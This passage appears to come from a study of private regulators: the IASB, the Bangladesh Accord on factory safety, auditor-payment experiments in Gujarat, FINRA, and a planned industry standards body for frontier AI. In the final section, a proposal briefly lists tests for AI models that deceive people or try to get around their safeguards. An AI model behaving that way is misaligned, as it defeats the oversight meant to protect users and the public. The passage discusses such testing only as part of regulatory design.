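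The IASB does better on throughput legitimacy than any other body discussed so far. An outsider can follow an argument from the first staff paper to the final vote and see who dissented, which is impossible at the European committee writing standards for the AI Act.

### Europe's power to refuse

The EU has required listed companies to use the IASB's standards in their group accounts since 2005, but it did not give the IASB the power to change European law. The EU must endorse each standard before it takes effect there, and one of the tests is whether the standard serves the European public good. Endorsement matters more here than it does for harmonised standards because listed companies must use the endorsed accounting standards, while companies may ignore harmonised standards if they can show compliance another way.

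The first serious test was IAS 39, the standard on financial instruments. Many banks lend at fixed rates for years and fund the loans with deposits that customers can withdraw at any time but mostly leave alone. Banks use other contracts to protect against changes in interest rates. They wanted their accounts to show gains and losses on those contracts next to the opposite changes in the value of their loans and deposits, so that the two would roughly cancel out.

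In 2004 the IASB made some concessions. It let banks apply this treatment to whole portfolios, and it restricted a fair-value option that had worried the Europeans. But it would not let banks treat stable deposits as long-term debts whose value moved with interest rates. It reasoned that if customers can demand €100 million today, the bank cannot record the debt at €95 million. The EU then endorsed IAS 39 without the provisions it disliked, an exclusion accountants call the carve-out.

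Kabir treats the carve-out as proof of the IASB's resilience, because the board accepted a public rejection rather than abandon a principle. There was also a good technical argument for the concession on portfolios, since banks do manage these risks across many loans at once. The concession on fair value is harder to defend. Japan's standard-setter had raised a similar objection, and the IASB had rejected it. When the IASB's Japanese member complained, the deputy chair pointed out that the EU had committed itself to the standards and made up some 95 per cent of the IASB's constituents at the time, while Japan had made no such commitment. This fits Black's hypothesis that a regulator listens most to those it depends on.

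Endorsement can also slow a standard that the EU eventually accepts. IFRS 8, which covers how companies report the results of their separate businesses, was almost identical to an American rule. The European Parliament held its own consultation on it, and the Commission had to study its likely effects before the EU adopted it. According to interviews that Kabir cites, critics objected less to the content than to the way an American rule had become a European one.

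### October 2008

During the financial crisis, banks had to report heavy losses on assets in their trading category, which they valued at market prices. European public bodies pressed the IASB to let banks move assets out of that category, and a second carve-out looked likely. The trustees suspended the usual due process, including normal consultation, and the IASB amended IAS 39 in October 2008.

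Suppose the bank in the earlier example had moved its bonds out of the trading category while they were still worth €95 million. A later fall to €70 million would not have automatically reduced its reported profit, as long as the borrowers seemed able to pay. But the IASB required banks to disclose the effect of such a move, so a careful investor could still find the loss in the notes to the accounts.

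The IASB remained Europe's accounting standard-setter by breaking its own rules. This clearly fails Buchanan and Keohane's standard, which requires an institution to follow its declared procedures. A better procedure would not have helped much, because the trustees set aside the one they had.

European institutions concluded from the crisis that the IASB answered to nobody. The European Parliament and the Commission had complained for years that the trustees chose their own successors, and in an earlier review the trustees had offered only an advisory group on appointments. The SEC's staff and investor groups worried more about political interference. Before the leaders of the G20 group of large economies met in November 2008, the Foundation wrote to President George W. Bush to defend its independence.

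The Monitoring Board was a compromise between these positions. It gave governments a say over the trustees but left the standards to the experts. The trustees approved it in January 2009, under what Kabir describes as intense pressure from the G20 and European public bodies. In April the G20 leaders asked for further changes, including a larger role for bank supervisors and emerging markets. *Metonyms and Metaphor*, a study of how the IASB used the phrase "public interest" after the crisis, treats the April declaration as a turning point.

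The Monitoring Board probably could not prevent a repeat of October 2008. It has no power to stop the trustees from suspending the procedure, and one of its members is the European Commission, which takes part in endorsement. The Board does give governments a formal way to raise an urgent issue and get an answer, which may make them less inclined to make threats. Kabir's review found no later case in which the IASB gave way so completely.

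### Who takes part and who is heard

Most research on participation counts comment letters, because they are public. Kabir cites a study by Jorissen and colleagues in which the average consultation drew about 65 letters in the last years of the IASB's predecessor and about 101 in the IASB's early years. Companies that prepare accounts send the most letters, while investors, whom the standards are meant to serve, send the fewest. Letters come mainly from Europe, North America, Asia and Oceania, with few from Africa or South America. On the standard for leases, 184 letters came from Britain, 57 from Germany, 44 from France and 32 from Japan.

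Comment letters understate investors' participation, since many prefer meetings and advisory groups. The IASB has to make extra efforts to consult investors and report those efforts to the oversight committee, but it is less clear that it listens to them. Two standard-setters admitted to a researcher that they sometimes talked past investors, who wanted practical answers while the board argued about concepts. Other studies in Kabir's review found either that members and staff gave investors' views extra weight, or that they discounted those views because they thought investors lacked expertise, and decided for themselves what investors needed.

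Sending many letters does not guarantee influence. Bamber and McMeeking used letters, minutes and working-group notes to trace which proposals the IASB discussed and which it accepted. It discussed and accepted American proposals more often than those from other regions, but it rejected moderate British proposals more often. It also discussed accounting firms' proposals, but rejected their moderate and major ones more often than other groups'. Kabir finds these results reassuring about the influence of English-speaking countries and the audit firms. The results for audit firms support that view, but the American result suggests the opposite. A later study by Shields and colleagues, on financial instruments, found no advantage for English-speaking countries.

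Pelger and Spieß looked at an earlier stage, the IASB's first public consultation on its agenda, in 2011. Many replies came from a small group of regular participants, mostly European and North American organisations, international companies, auditors and national standard-setters. Respondents generally supported the IASB's priorities, but its questions may have led them to do so. The IASB's Advisory Council had already proposed the projects that the IASB went on to adopt, and Pelger and Spieß suspected that the consultation served mainly to legitimise an existing plan. They could not prove this, since a sensible plan would also have won support.

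Companies have had some of their clearest successes in stopping IASB projects. In the 2000s the IASB considered removing net income as a subtotal in company accounts, but kept it after the finance director of Nestlé organised a letter-writing campaign among companies in Europe, North America and Japan. In 2010 it shelved a plan to change how companies record uncertain liabilities, again because of opposition. Most studies of influence cover standards that the IASB finished, so they tend to miss such successes.

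### From audit firms to licences and governments

The IASB has no power to tax or to charge countries for using its standards. In its early years it relied heavily on the large accounting firms, which also supplied staff and board members. Kabir gives the accounting firms' share of contributions to the Foundation at several dates:

| Year | Share from large or international accounting firms |
|---|---|
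| 2000–05 | 20–25% |
| 2008 | 33% |
| 2016 | 32% |
| 2021 | 13% |

Accounting firms provided at most 16 per cent of the contributions to the IASB in 2025, since that figure also includes companies and other private contributors. But money is only one way to gain influence. Wingard, Bosman and Amisi (2016), in *The legitimacy of IFRS*, pointed out that accounting firms, large companies and national standard-setters lend staff to the IASB, which gives them a direct opportunity to lobby.

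Studies disagree on whether contributors get what they want. Hansen found no significant link between the size of a contribution and success in lobbying. Rey and colleagues found one for the lease standard, and Shields and colleagues found that contributors did better than non-contributors on financial instruments. Large contributors may also write better letters, so these links do not show that anyone bought a result. The links are still a good reason to welcome the decline in funding from audit firms.

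The decline has left a funding gap. The IASB ran a deficit of £1.4 million in 2025, while its newer sister board had a surplus of £2.5 million. The IFRS Foundation (2025) reported that just over a quarter of the jurisdictions that require the IASB's standards help to pay for it.

The trustees created the sister board, the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), in 2021. It writes rules on what companies must tell investors about climate change and other sustainability risks. It has the same trustees, Monitoring Board and voting rules as the IASB, but the Foundation keeps the two boards' funding separate:

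| Income in 2025 | IASB | ISSB |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictions, including start-up funding | £13.5m (48%) | £14.3m (38%) |
| Licences and other earned revenue | £12.2m (43%) | £14.4m (38%) |
| Philanthropies | under £0.1m | £6.6m (17%) |
| Companies, accounting firms and others | £2.6m (9%) | £2.5m (7%) |
| Total | £28.3m | £37.8m |

More than 45 jurisdictions already use the ISSB's standards, but much of its start-up money runs out in 2026. In August the IFRS Foundation (2026) announced that governments, philanthropies and other contributors had committed enough to fund the ISSB's work until 2031. Funders in Beijing, Frankfurt, Montreal and Tokyo helped the ISSB to open offices there, and it will get a seat in Geneva in 2027 with support from Swiss authorities and private donors. None of these funders gets a vote, but the trustees would find it awkward to close an office that its host was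 paying for.

The IASB may draw on its reserves while the Foundation looks for more money from governments, financial markets and licences. The trustees plan to cut each board from fourteen members to ten by the end of 2028. World Accounting Report's *Editorial* (2025) attributed the cut largely to pressure on costs. Steven Maijoor, a Dutch bank supervisor who previously chaired the oversight committee, will lead the trustees, and Sam Woods is the new chair of the IASB.

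Shrinking the boards affects representation and voting. In a draft constitution open for comment until 16 November, the IFRS Foundation (2026) proposed reducing the normal IASB allocation for Europe, the Americas and Asia–Oceania from four seats each to two. Africa would keep its one seat, and the remaining members could come from anywhere. The proposal would also lower the number of votes a ten-member board needs to approve a standard from eight to seven, so blocking one would take four members instead of three.

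### Can experts replace representatives?

The best evidence for expert rule comes from cases where the IASB defied most of those who commented on its proposals. Companies that paid managers in share options used to have good reason to leave the cost out of their accounts, because this made profits look higher. When the IASB proposed to count options as an expense, most people who wrote in opposed it. The IASB went ahead, helped by political hostility to corporate lobbying after Enron collapsed. It also made companies put most leases on their balance sheets, with exemptions for short and small ones, despite objections from firms that rent equipment and property. If the IASB had used the FSC's voting rules, a chamber of companies could have vetoed both standards.

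The choice of experts, however, partly determines the rules. In one study of IASB debates, members from universities tended to stress whether a figure was relevant to investors, while former company accountants cared more about whether it was reliable. Another study described a group of members from English-speaking countries who had worked together before and shared a preference for fair value. The trustees acknowledged that membership matters when they dropped technical expertise as the foremost qualification in 2005 and set a geographical mix in 2009, which they had first resisted as a threat to independence.

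Expertise also cannot settle whom accounts are for. The IASB writes its standards for investors and lenders, but a bank supervisor may care more about preventing a panic, and a trade union about whether an employer can afford a pay rise. In 2013 a report for the EU argued that accounting standards should not endanger financial stability. The Foundation rejected any responsibility for stability and replied that honest accounts would support it in the long run. It later added financial stability to its assessments of new standards. *Metonyms and Metaphor* argues that the IASB redefined the public interest in ways that restored its own technocratic power.

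Kabir concludes that, except in 2008, the IASB has largely kept its independence and that no single group has captured it. Critics reply that it serves capital markets and the large audit firms. Kabir has the better case on the audit firms, which now contribute less money and whose proposals the IASB often turns down. The critics are right about capital markets, but serving them is the Foundation's stated mission. Studies that compare comment letters with finished standards can show whether a group won an argument, but not whether the IASB should have been asking a different question.

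A 2015 study for the European Parliament acknowledged the IASB's extensive efforts to consult but warned that these "should not be mistaken for democratic participation". IFRS Foundation staff answered in *Strategic Work Plan 2016* (2016) that the IASB cannot impose its standards on anyone and that the EU keeps its sovereignty through endorsement. This is a good answer for the EU, which has experts to examine each standard and has rejected part of one. It is much less convincing for a small country that needs foreign investors and has nobody on the board. Such a country can legally reject a standard, but it would have to write its own and persuade investors to trust it.

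## Factory safety in Bangladesh: from company-paid audits to a binding agreement

Companies that follow the IASB's standards hire their own auditors, and clothing brands long relied on similar commercial audits to check their suppliers' factories. Two disasters discredited that system. On 11 September 2012, a fire killed more than 250 workers at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, that had received a certificate for good working conditions three weeks earlier. On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, which housed factories that auditors had visited, collapsed and killed at least 1,138 people. After the second disaster, brands and trade unions signed a contract, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, under which unions could take a brand to arbitration for neglecting safety at its suppliers.

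### What the auditors had looked for

On 20 August 2012, the Italian firm RINA certified the Ali Enterprises factory under SA8000, the working-conditions standard of Social Accountability International (SAI), a New York non-profit, according to SAI's *Q & A* (2012). ECCHR, a human rights group that brings legal cases, says RINA had left the audit to a subcontractor in Karachi. Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster* reported that two inspectors covered nine subjects, including health and safety, so their job included checking the fire exits. Survivors of the fire that followed nevertheless described locked exits and barred windows. A Pakistani court later found that extortionists had started the fire, but the death toll was so high because people could not get out.

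The factory owners' lawyer cited the certificate in their defence, according to a press report archived by News Sniffer. An accreditation agency oversaw certifiers such as RINA but had not prevented the mistake. In 2018 survivors and labour groups complained to the Italian office that mediates disputes under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. RINA refused to sign the resulting agreement, which would have provided payments to the families and required RINA to improve its audits, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*.

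The German firm TÜV Rheinland had audited Phantom Apparel, one of five factories in Rana Plaza, for a member of the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), an association of buyers. Human Rights Watch (2018) reported that TÜV said after the collapse that BSCI's audit system did not cover fire and building safety. TÜV's audit report had nonetheless described the construction quality as good, according to ECCHR's *More for show than safety*. Bureau Veritas had carried out audits there for the Canadian retailer Loblaw, also without express instructions to assess the structure. Canadian courts later dismissed the claims over the collapse, as BTW Media notes.

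In HuffPost's *Bangladesh Collapse Shows Safety Audit Shortcomings*, BSCI's director, Lorenz Berzau, said that BSCI's auditors were not building engineers and warned people "not to expect too much from the social audit". A garment worker said in the same article that factory owners told workers what to say to auditors.

The two failures therefore need different remedies. In Karachi, the inspectors missed hazards they were supposed to find. Factories sometimes seek and pay for SA8000 audits themselves, as Short, Toffel and Hugill note in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), which may make an auditor reluctant to fail them. At Rana Plaza, a buyer commissioned the TÜV audit, and a more independent auditor with the same checklist would still not have tested the building's columns. Even a correct finding might not have protected the workers. Large cracks appeared in the building the day before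 it fell, and an engineer warned that it was unsafe, but managers ordered people back to work the next morning.

### What the Accord required

Unions and campaigners had tried to negotiate a safety agreement before Rana Plaza collapsed. Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour groups, says that brands and the factory owners' associations failed to follow up on an early draft, and that Gap contributed to a later text but would not sign it. The text of the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) was ready nineteen days after the collapse. More than 200 companies eventually signed the five-year agreement with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and their Bangladeshi affiliates.

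A steering committee ran the programme. Companies and unions each had up to three seats, and the International Labour Organization supplied a neutral chair. The committee sought consensus but could decide by majority. This arrangement gave the unions much more power than they had in company-run audit programmes, but factory owners, the government and NGOs had places only on an advisory board.

The committee appointed a chief safety inspector, who could not work for a brand, union or factory at the same time. The committee could not interfere with the inspector's timetable or reports without clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. A brand with its own good inspection programme could have the findings included, but the chief inspector's staff still had to visit each of its factories at least once.

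Factories that were more important to a brand got more attention. Inspections, repairs and safety training had to cover factories that together made at least 30 per cent of the brand's production in Bangladesh. Its other major or long-term suppliers received inspections and repairs. These two groups together had to account for at least 65 per cent of production. The remaining factories got a limited inspection for serious hazards, and any that proved dangerous also had to make repairs.

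Factory managers, workers' representatives and brands received each report within two weeks of the inspection. The inspector had to publish the report and any repair plan within six weeks, and could publicly name factories that were slow to act. The Accord also published a list of all the suppliers, but did not reveal which brand bought from which factory.

Brands had to make their suppliers carry out repairs by fixed deadlines. If a supplier refused, the brand had to warn it and, if that failed, stop buying from it. A factory that closed for repairs had to keep paying its workers for up to six months. Unlike the workers at Rana Plaza, workers could also refuse to enter a building they reasonably believed was unsafe and still be paid.

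Factories often lacked the money for repairs, so the Accord obliged brands to negotiate terms that made the work affordable, whether through prices, loans, joint investment or direct payment. For the first two years, brands also could not reduce their orders from the more important factories as long as the business remained viable. These duties were looser than the inspection rules, because a brand could argue at length about whether a price made repairs affordable, but not about whether an inspection report was late.

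Brands also paid for the inspections, in proportion to how much they produced in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. If the annual budget were $10 million, then leaving aside minimum fees, a brand with 3 per cent of production would owe $300,000, and one with 8 per cent would owe $500,000 instead of $800,000. The cap favoured large brands, but no company would supply more than a twentieth of such a budget, so the inspectors would not depend on any one of them.

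Either side could bring a dispute to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide it by majority vote. The losing side could then take the dispute to binding arbitration, and the winner could enforce the award in the courts of the other side's home country. The New York Convention, an international treaty, obliges courts in most countries to enforce foreign arbitration awards. No other private regulator discussed so far gives outsiders such a direct way to make the regulated companies pay.

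### The unions' two arbitration cases

IndustriALL and UNI first used this clause in 2016, when they brought cases against two fashion brands on 8 July and 11 October, according to the law firm Freshfields. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague administered both. IndustriALL said the cases concerned whether the brands had made suppliers meet the repair deadlines and had negotiated terms that let the suppliers afford the repairs. The brands' names remained confidential.

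Both brands settled before the arbitrators ruled on these questions, the first in December 2017 and the second in January 2018. The second agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union fund for supply-chain workers, according to IndustriALL. The unions estimated that the two settlements would cover repairs at over 200 factories, the law firm LALIVE reported in *The accord on fire and building safety in Bangladesh* (2018). The tribunal closed both cases on 17 July 2018, after the brands had met the terms (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations*, 2018).

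The cases showed that unions could get money from a brand that had neglected its suppliers. But $2 million divided among 150 factories is about $13,000 each, which would probably help more with fire doors than with strengthening a building. The settlements also set no precedent on how much help a brand owes its suppliers, and secrecy protected the two companies from the bad publicity that private regulators usually rely on. Enforcement was also expensive. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018) acknowledges that the law firm Covington & Burling represented the unions for free, help that a small Bangladeshi union could hardly count on.

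The threat of arbitration may have mattered more than the two cases themselves. The Accord required brands to stop buying from factories that refused inspections or repairs, and a brand that kept buying from one risked being taken to arbitration. Several brands had complied, and Freshfields considered the requirement one of the Accord's most powerful provisions.

### Repairs, wages and the company-run alternative

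A group of mostly North American retailers, including Walmart and Gap, objected to the Accord's legal liability and did not join. In July 2013 they founded their own five-year programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Like the Accord, it inspected factories, published results, trained workers and required members to drop factories that refused to make repairs. Its board included both company executives and outsiders. But unions were not parties to the agreement, so they could not take an Alliance member to arbitration.

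The Accord inspected more than 1,600 factories, which employed over two million people. When the first agreement expired in May 2018, the Accord reported that factories had fixed about 85 per cent of the hazards found in its initial inspections. The Alliance, with fewer than half as many factories, reported 93 per cent of repairs complete when it closed at the end of that year.

These figures do not show that the Alliance was the better programme, because each organisation reported on its own work, many factories supplied members of both, and either could improve its percentage by dropping the factories that refused to cooperate. They do make it hard to argue that factories repair their buildings only when unions can sue the buyers. However, the Alliance worked alongside a stricter rival and under intense public attention, so its members would have had trouble explaining a much worse record.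 The Accord's clearest advantage is that it lasted. The unions could bargain for repeated renewals, while the Alliance's members replaced the Alliance with a looser programme.

Even thorough inspections missed hazards outside their scope. In July 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory covered by the Accord, and killed more than ten people. The Accord's engineers had checked the building, its wiring and its fire safety, but their inspections did not cover boilers. The Accord later added boilers to its inspection programme.

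The effect on wages is harder to isolate. The Accord did not regulate pay, and the government raised the minimum wage for garment workers from 3,000 to 5,300 taka a month in late 2013, so comparing wages before and after Rana Plaza would not separate the Accord's effect from that of the raise. Laura Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024) provides better evidence from a randomised trial in 84 of the Alliance's supplier factories. The Alliance's buyers pressed some of the factories to set up the joint safety committees of workers and managers that Bangladeshi law required. Stronger committees produced small improvements in safety, and Boudreau found no negative effects on wages, employment or productivity. The trial tested only the committees, not the programme's expensive building repairs, which might have affected jobs more.

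### Owners and the government take a share of control

Bangladeshi factory owners complained that foreign brands demanded expensive repairs while pressing them for lower prices. The government objected to a foreign-run body acting as a regulator on its territory. After a dispute with a factory that the Accord had barred from supplying its member brands, the High Court ordered the Accord in 2018 to close its Dhaka office. An appeal court let the Accord stay after it agreed in May 2019 to hand its work to a new local organisation.

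The RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council took over in June 2020. Factory owners, brands and unions have equal numbers of seats on its board. The owners had a good claim to a vote, since they have to carry out the repairs and pay for most of them. The council is an improvement by Mena and Palazzo's criterion of inclusion. But the owners now help supervise the inspectors of their own factories, and owners and brands together outnumber the unions by two to one.

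The change also threatened the duties that unions could enforce. The government backed the council, but unions and NGOs feared that it would not hold each brand to legally binding obligations, according to FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord extended by three months*. In 2021 the unions threatened to leave the council unless brands renewed those obligations, Eastern Eye reported. If the unions had left, only the brands and their suppliers would have run the safety programme. A new agreement, the International Accord, took effect that September.

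Since then, the brands' legal duties have come from a contract with the unions, while the council has inspected the Bangladeshi factories. The parties renewed this arrangement in 2023 with a framework agreement that can cover several countries and a separate agreement for Bangladesh, both effective from 1 November, according to Just Style. Dividing the roles this way is a sensible compromise, since a government is much less likely to object to a foreign brand's promises than to foreign inspectors. Its weakness is that unions can hold a brand to the council's findings but have only a third of the council's seats.

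Brands and unions also set up a Pakistan Accord, ten years after the Ali Enterprises fire. It runs until the end of 2026 and then renews automatically for three years (International Accord's *Brands and Trade Unions Extend Pakistan Accord for Continued Worker Safety Improvements*). More than 100 companies had signed the extension, but IndustriALL said four brands, including Hugo Boss and LPP, did not intend to sign. The unions could criticise these brands but could not take them to arbitration, because the contract binds only its signatories.

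In September 2026 the International Accord (2026) announced that 300 brands had joined, more than had signed any earlier version. They bought from over 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan that employed more than 3.4 million workers. Membership has grown even though brands know that unions have used the arbitration clause, perhaps because a large company can bear the risk of a $2.3 million settlement.

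The state can still order a factory to stop production, which no private programme can do. In July 2026 Bangladesh's factory inspectorate halted production at three garment factories over building safety (Singsit, 2026, *DIFE halts production at three garment factories over safety concerns*). A factory can lose its foreign customers under the Accord, but if it sells to other buyers it can keep operating until the government closes it.

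### Who should pay the auditor?

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 many of its plants have had to submit an annual audit by a private firm, which measures their pollution in three visits. The plants chose and paid these firms, much as landowners choose and pay FSC certifiers. Existing rules to keep auditors honest required them to renew their licence every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed their licence to be revoked for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

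Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One kept the usual arrangement. For the other, the researchers changed the rules in several ways at once:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
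- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900 at the time.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

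Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took repeat readings at plants under the old system, which the plants' auditors had not expected. The auditors' and engineers' results differed most for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the limit, while the engineers found that 59 per cent did.

| | Plant hires the auditor | Reformed system |
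|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to engineers | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

"Just below" here means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. The cluster of readings in that range suggests that auditors were inventing results that would look legal but unremarkable. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked in both groups, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting more honest auditors.

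Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group about six months after the last audits, mainly because the dirtiest plants had cut their water pollution. The estimate shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers limit the influence of a few extreme readings, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Plants had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator punished the worst offenders severely. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the water or power of about a tenth of them.

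Every plant in the reformed group got random assignment, central payment, a higher flat fee and repeat readings together, so the trial cannot show what any one of these changes would have achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues thought the changes reinforced one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would attract business despite the occasional repeat reading. Without repeat readings, an auditor could take a bribe on top of the higher fee.

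The bonus for accuracy is a partial exception because it started only in the second year. Reported pollution in the reformed group then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. But the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the rise.

Factory audits provide rougher evidence on the effect of who pays. Short and colleagues analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory over time and controlled for features of the audit, such as team size. Auditors recorded 8 per cent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the buyer did, an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5. They also recorded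 4 per cent fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. Teams recorded about one more violation when their best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses instead of two.

The 8 per cent is not directly comparable with the 80 per cent in Gujarat. Short and colleagues had no repeat inspections to show how many violations the factories really had, and they could not assign payment at random. They also studied a smaller change, since the auditing company still had customers to keep whoever paid. A buyer may want the truth about a supplier, but it also wants its clothes on time. Their data are also limited on the kind of danger that brought down Rana Plaza, because the company's safety checklist had eight items on toilets but no section on the structure of the building.

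The two studies suggest that having someone other than the audited firm pay the auditor helps a little, but that a larger gain requires taking the choice of auditor away from the firm and checking the auditor's work. The Accord gave the choice of inspectors to a chief inspector and paid them from a common fund, an arrangement that could also be used to assign evaluators to AI developers. Its 2013 text had no equivalent of Gujarat's repeat readings and relied instead on published reports, which workers could compare with conditions in their own factories.

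## The Standards Authority for Frontier AI planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a safety body for their industry in 2026. They did so without a disaster on the scale of Rana Plaza, where more than a thousand people died before clothing brands accepted binding inspections. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), would set standards for companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 at the latest, without government oversight.

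By early December 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did not appear to have published a charter for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), appointed its chief executive or started its work. Most of what outsiders know about SAFA comes from press reports that rely on unnamed sources. It is clearer that the companies want to copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates brokers in the United States.

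### How FINRA works

In 1938 Congress allowed brokers to form associations that would regulate their own members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered the following year, and in 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to become FINRA. FINRA is a private non-profit corporation, but a firm that wants to trade securities for the American public almost always has to join. FINRA writes rules for its more than 3,000 member firms, inspects them and fines them. It can also expel a firm, which usually puts it out of business.

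FINRA's members fund it through fees based on their revenue, staff and trading. Because membership is compulsory, a broker who dislikes a decision cannot withhold fees without giving up the business. This protects FINRA's budget as well as its authority.

Public governors, who cannot have significant ties to the industry, outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board. Members elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, one from a medium-sized firm and three from large ones. The board itself chooses the public governors. In this respect FINRA is supervised less closely than the IFRS Foundation, whose trustees need the approval of public authorities.

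The SEC has much more control over the rules. FINRA must file each proposed rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then normally has between 45 and 240 days to approve or reject it. Some changes, such as new fees, take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative. A broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, which may reduce or cancel the penalty, and finally to a federal court. These powers make FINRA more accountable than the European Commission's power over harmonised standards makes the standards bodies, because the Commission can refuse a text but cannot rewrite it.

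The public majority on the board grew out of a scandal. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz studied 100 heavily traded stocks on Nasdaq, the stock market that NASD then owned. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of the stocks dealers almost never quoted an odd number of eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes lost at least $250 to the dealers, compared with $125 if the gap had been one eighth.

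In 1996 the SEC concluded that NASD had failed to police the dealers, who had too much influence over it. NASD agreed to give at least half the seats on its board to people from outside the industry and to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. The SEC had supervised NASD throughout, so federal oversight did not prevent this capture, but it did give the SEC the power to correct it.

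### The constitutional challenge from Alpine Securities

Brokers have challenged FINRA in court because it is a private body that exercises public power. Alpine Securities, a small brokerage in Salt Lake City, brought the best-known recent case. In 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money and charged them unreasonable fees. The panel ordered Alpine to stop and expelled it, but the expulsion did not take effect while Alpine appealed within FINRA. In 2023 FINRA accused Alpine of ignoring the order to stop, and opened a fast-track case in which an expulsion would take effect before the SEC could review it.

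Alpine argued that FINRA used government power without government control. It objected that FINRA's hearing officers judge disciplinary cases although no federal official appoints them. It also relied on the private nondelegation doctrine, under which a private body may help a federal agency regulate only if the agency remains in charge.

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington held that Alpine was likely to succeed in arguing that FINRA may not expel a firm before the SEC can review the decision, because a later review would come too late to save the business. FINRA could continue its fast-track hearing but could not expel Alpine in the meantime. The court did not decide whether the hearing officers' position was lawful, because Alpine had not shown that it needed immediate relief on that question. One judge would have stopped the hearing. The Supreme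 Court declined to take the case in June 2025.

FINRA therefore kept its powers, apart from the power to expel a firm without prior review. The doctrine applies only to power that comes from the government, so a voluntary association can refuse to certify an AI model without raising any constitutional question. If a law required the association's approval before a model could be sold, a federal agency would probably need the power to overturn a refusal, and perhaps to review it before it took effect. Courts might be less strict about a delayed model than about an expelled broker, because most developers would survive the delay.

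### Hassabis's proposal

The idea of a FINRA for AI came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in July 2026. The government had just intervened in two releases without a settled procedure. In June an export-control order led Anthropic to disable its most powerful models, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. So AI companies had a commercial reason to want a predictable system, in addition to any concern about safety.

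In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed that the United States establish a federally overseen standards body, as either a self-regulatory organisation or a public-private partnership. Industry would provide most of its funding, because the body would need expensive computing power and staff who could otherwise work for AI companies.

The body would set thresholds on a group of benchmarks, and any developer whose model passed them would count as a "Frontier Lab". Frontier Labs would share new models with the body up to 30 days before release. Tests would check for dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with tests related to national security. After release, the developer would work with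 the body to fix any critical weakness found.

Taking part would be voluntary at first. Once the assessment had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass it before anyone could deploy it in the American market. The requirement would cover foreign models and open ones, which anyone can download and run. Models below the frontier would be exempt. If the dangers became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

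Hassabis recognised that companies should not set their own tests indefinitely. They would help develop the first tests, but the body would later build its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It would revise its tests often, perhaps every quarter. FINRA's procedure would be too slow for this. If each revision needed SEC approval and the SEC took the full 240 days, two more revisions would be due before the first was approved. An AI body would need either a faster overseer or permission to change its tests first and justify the changes afterwards.

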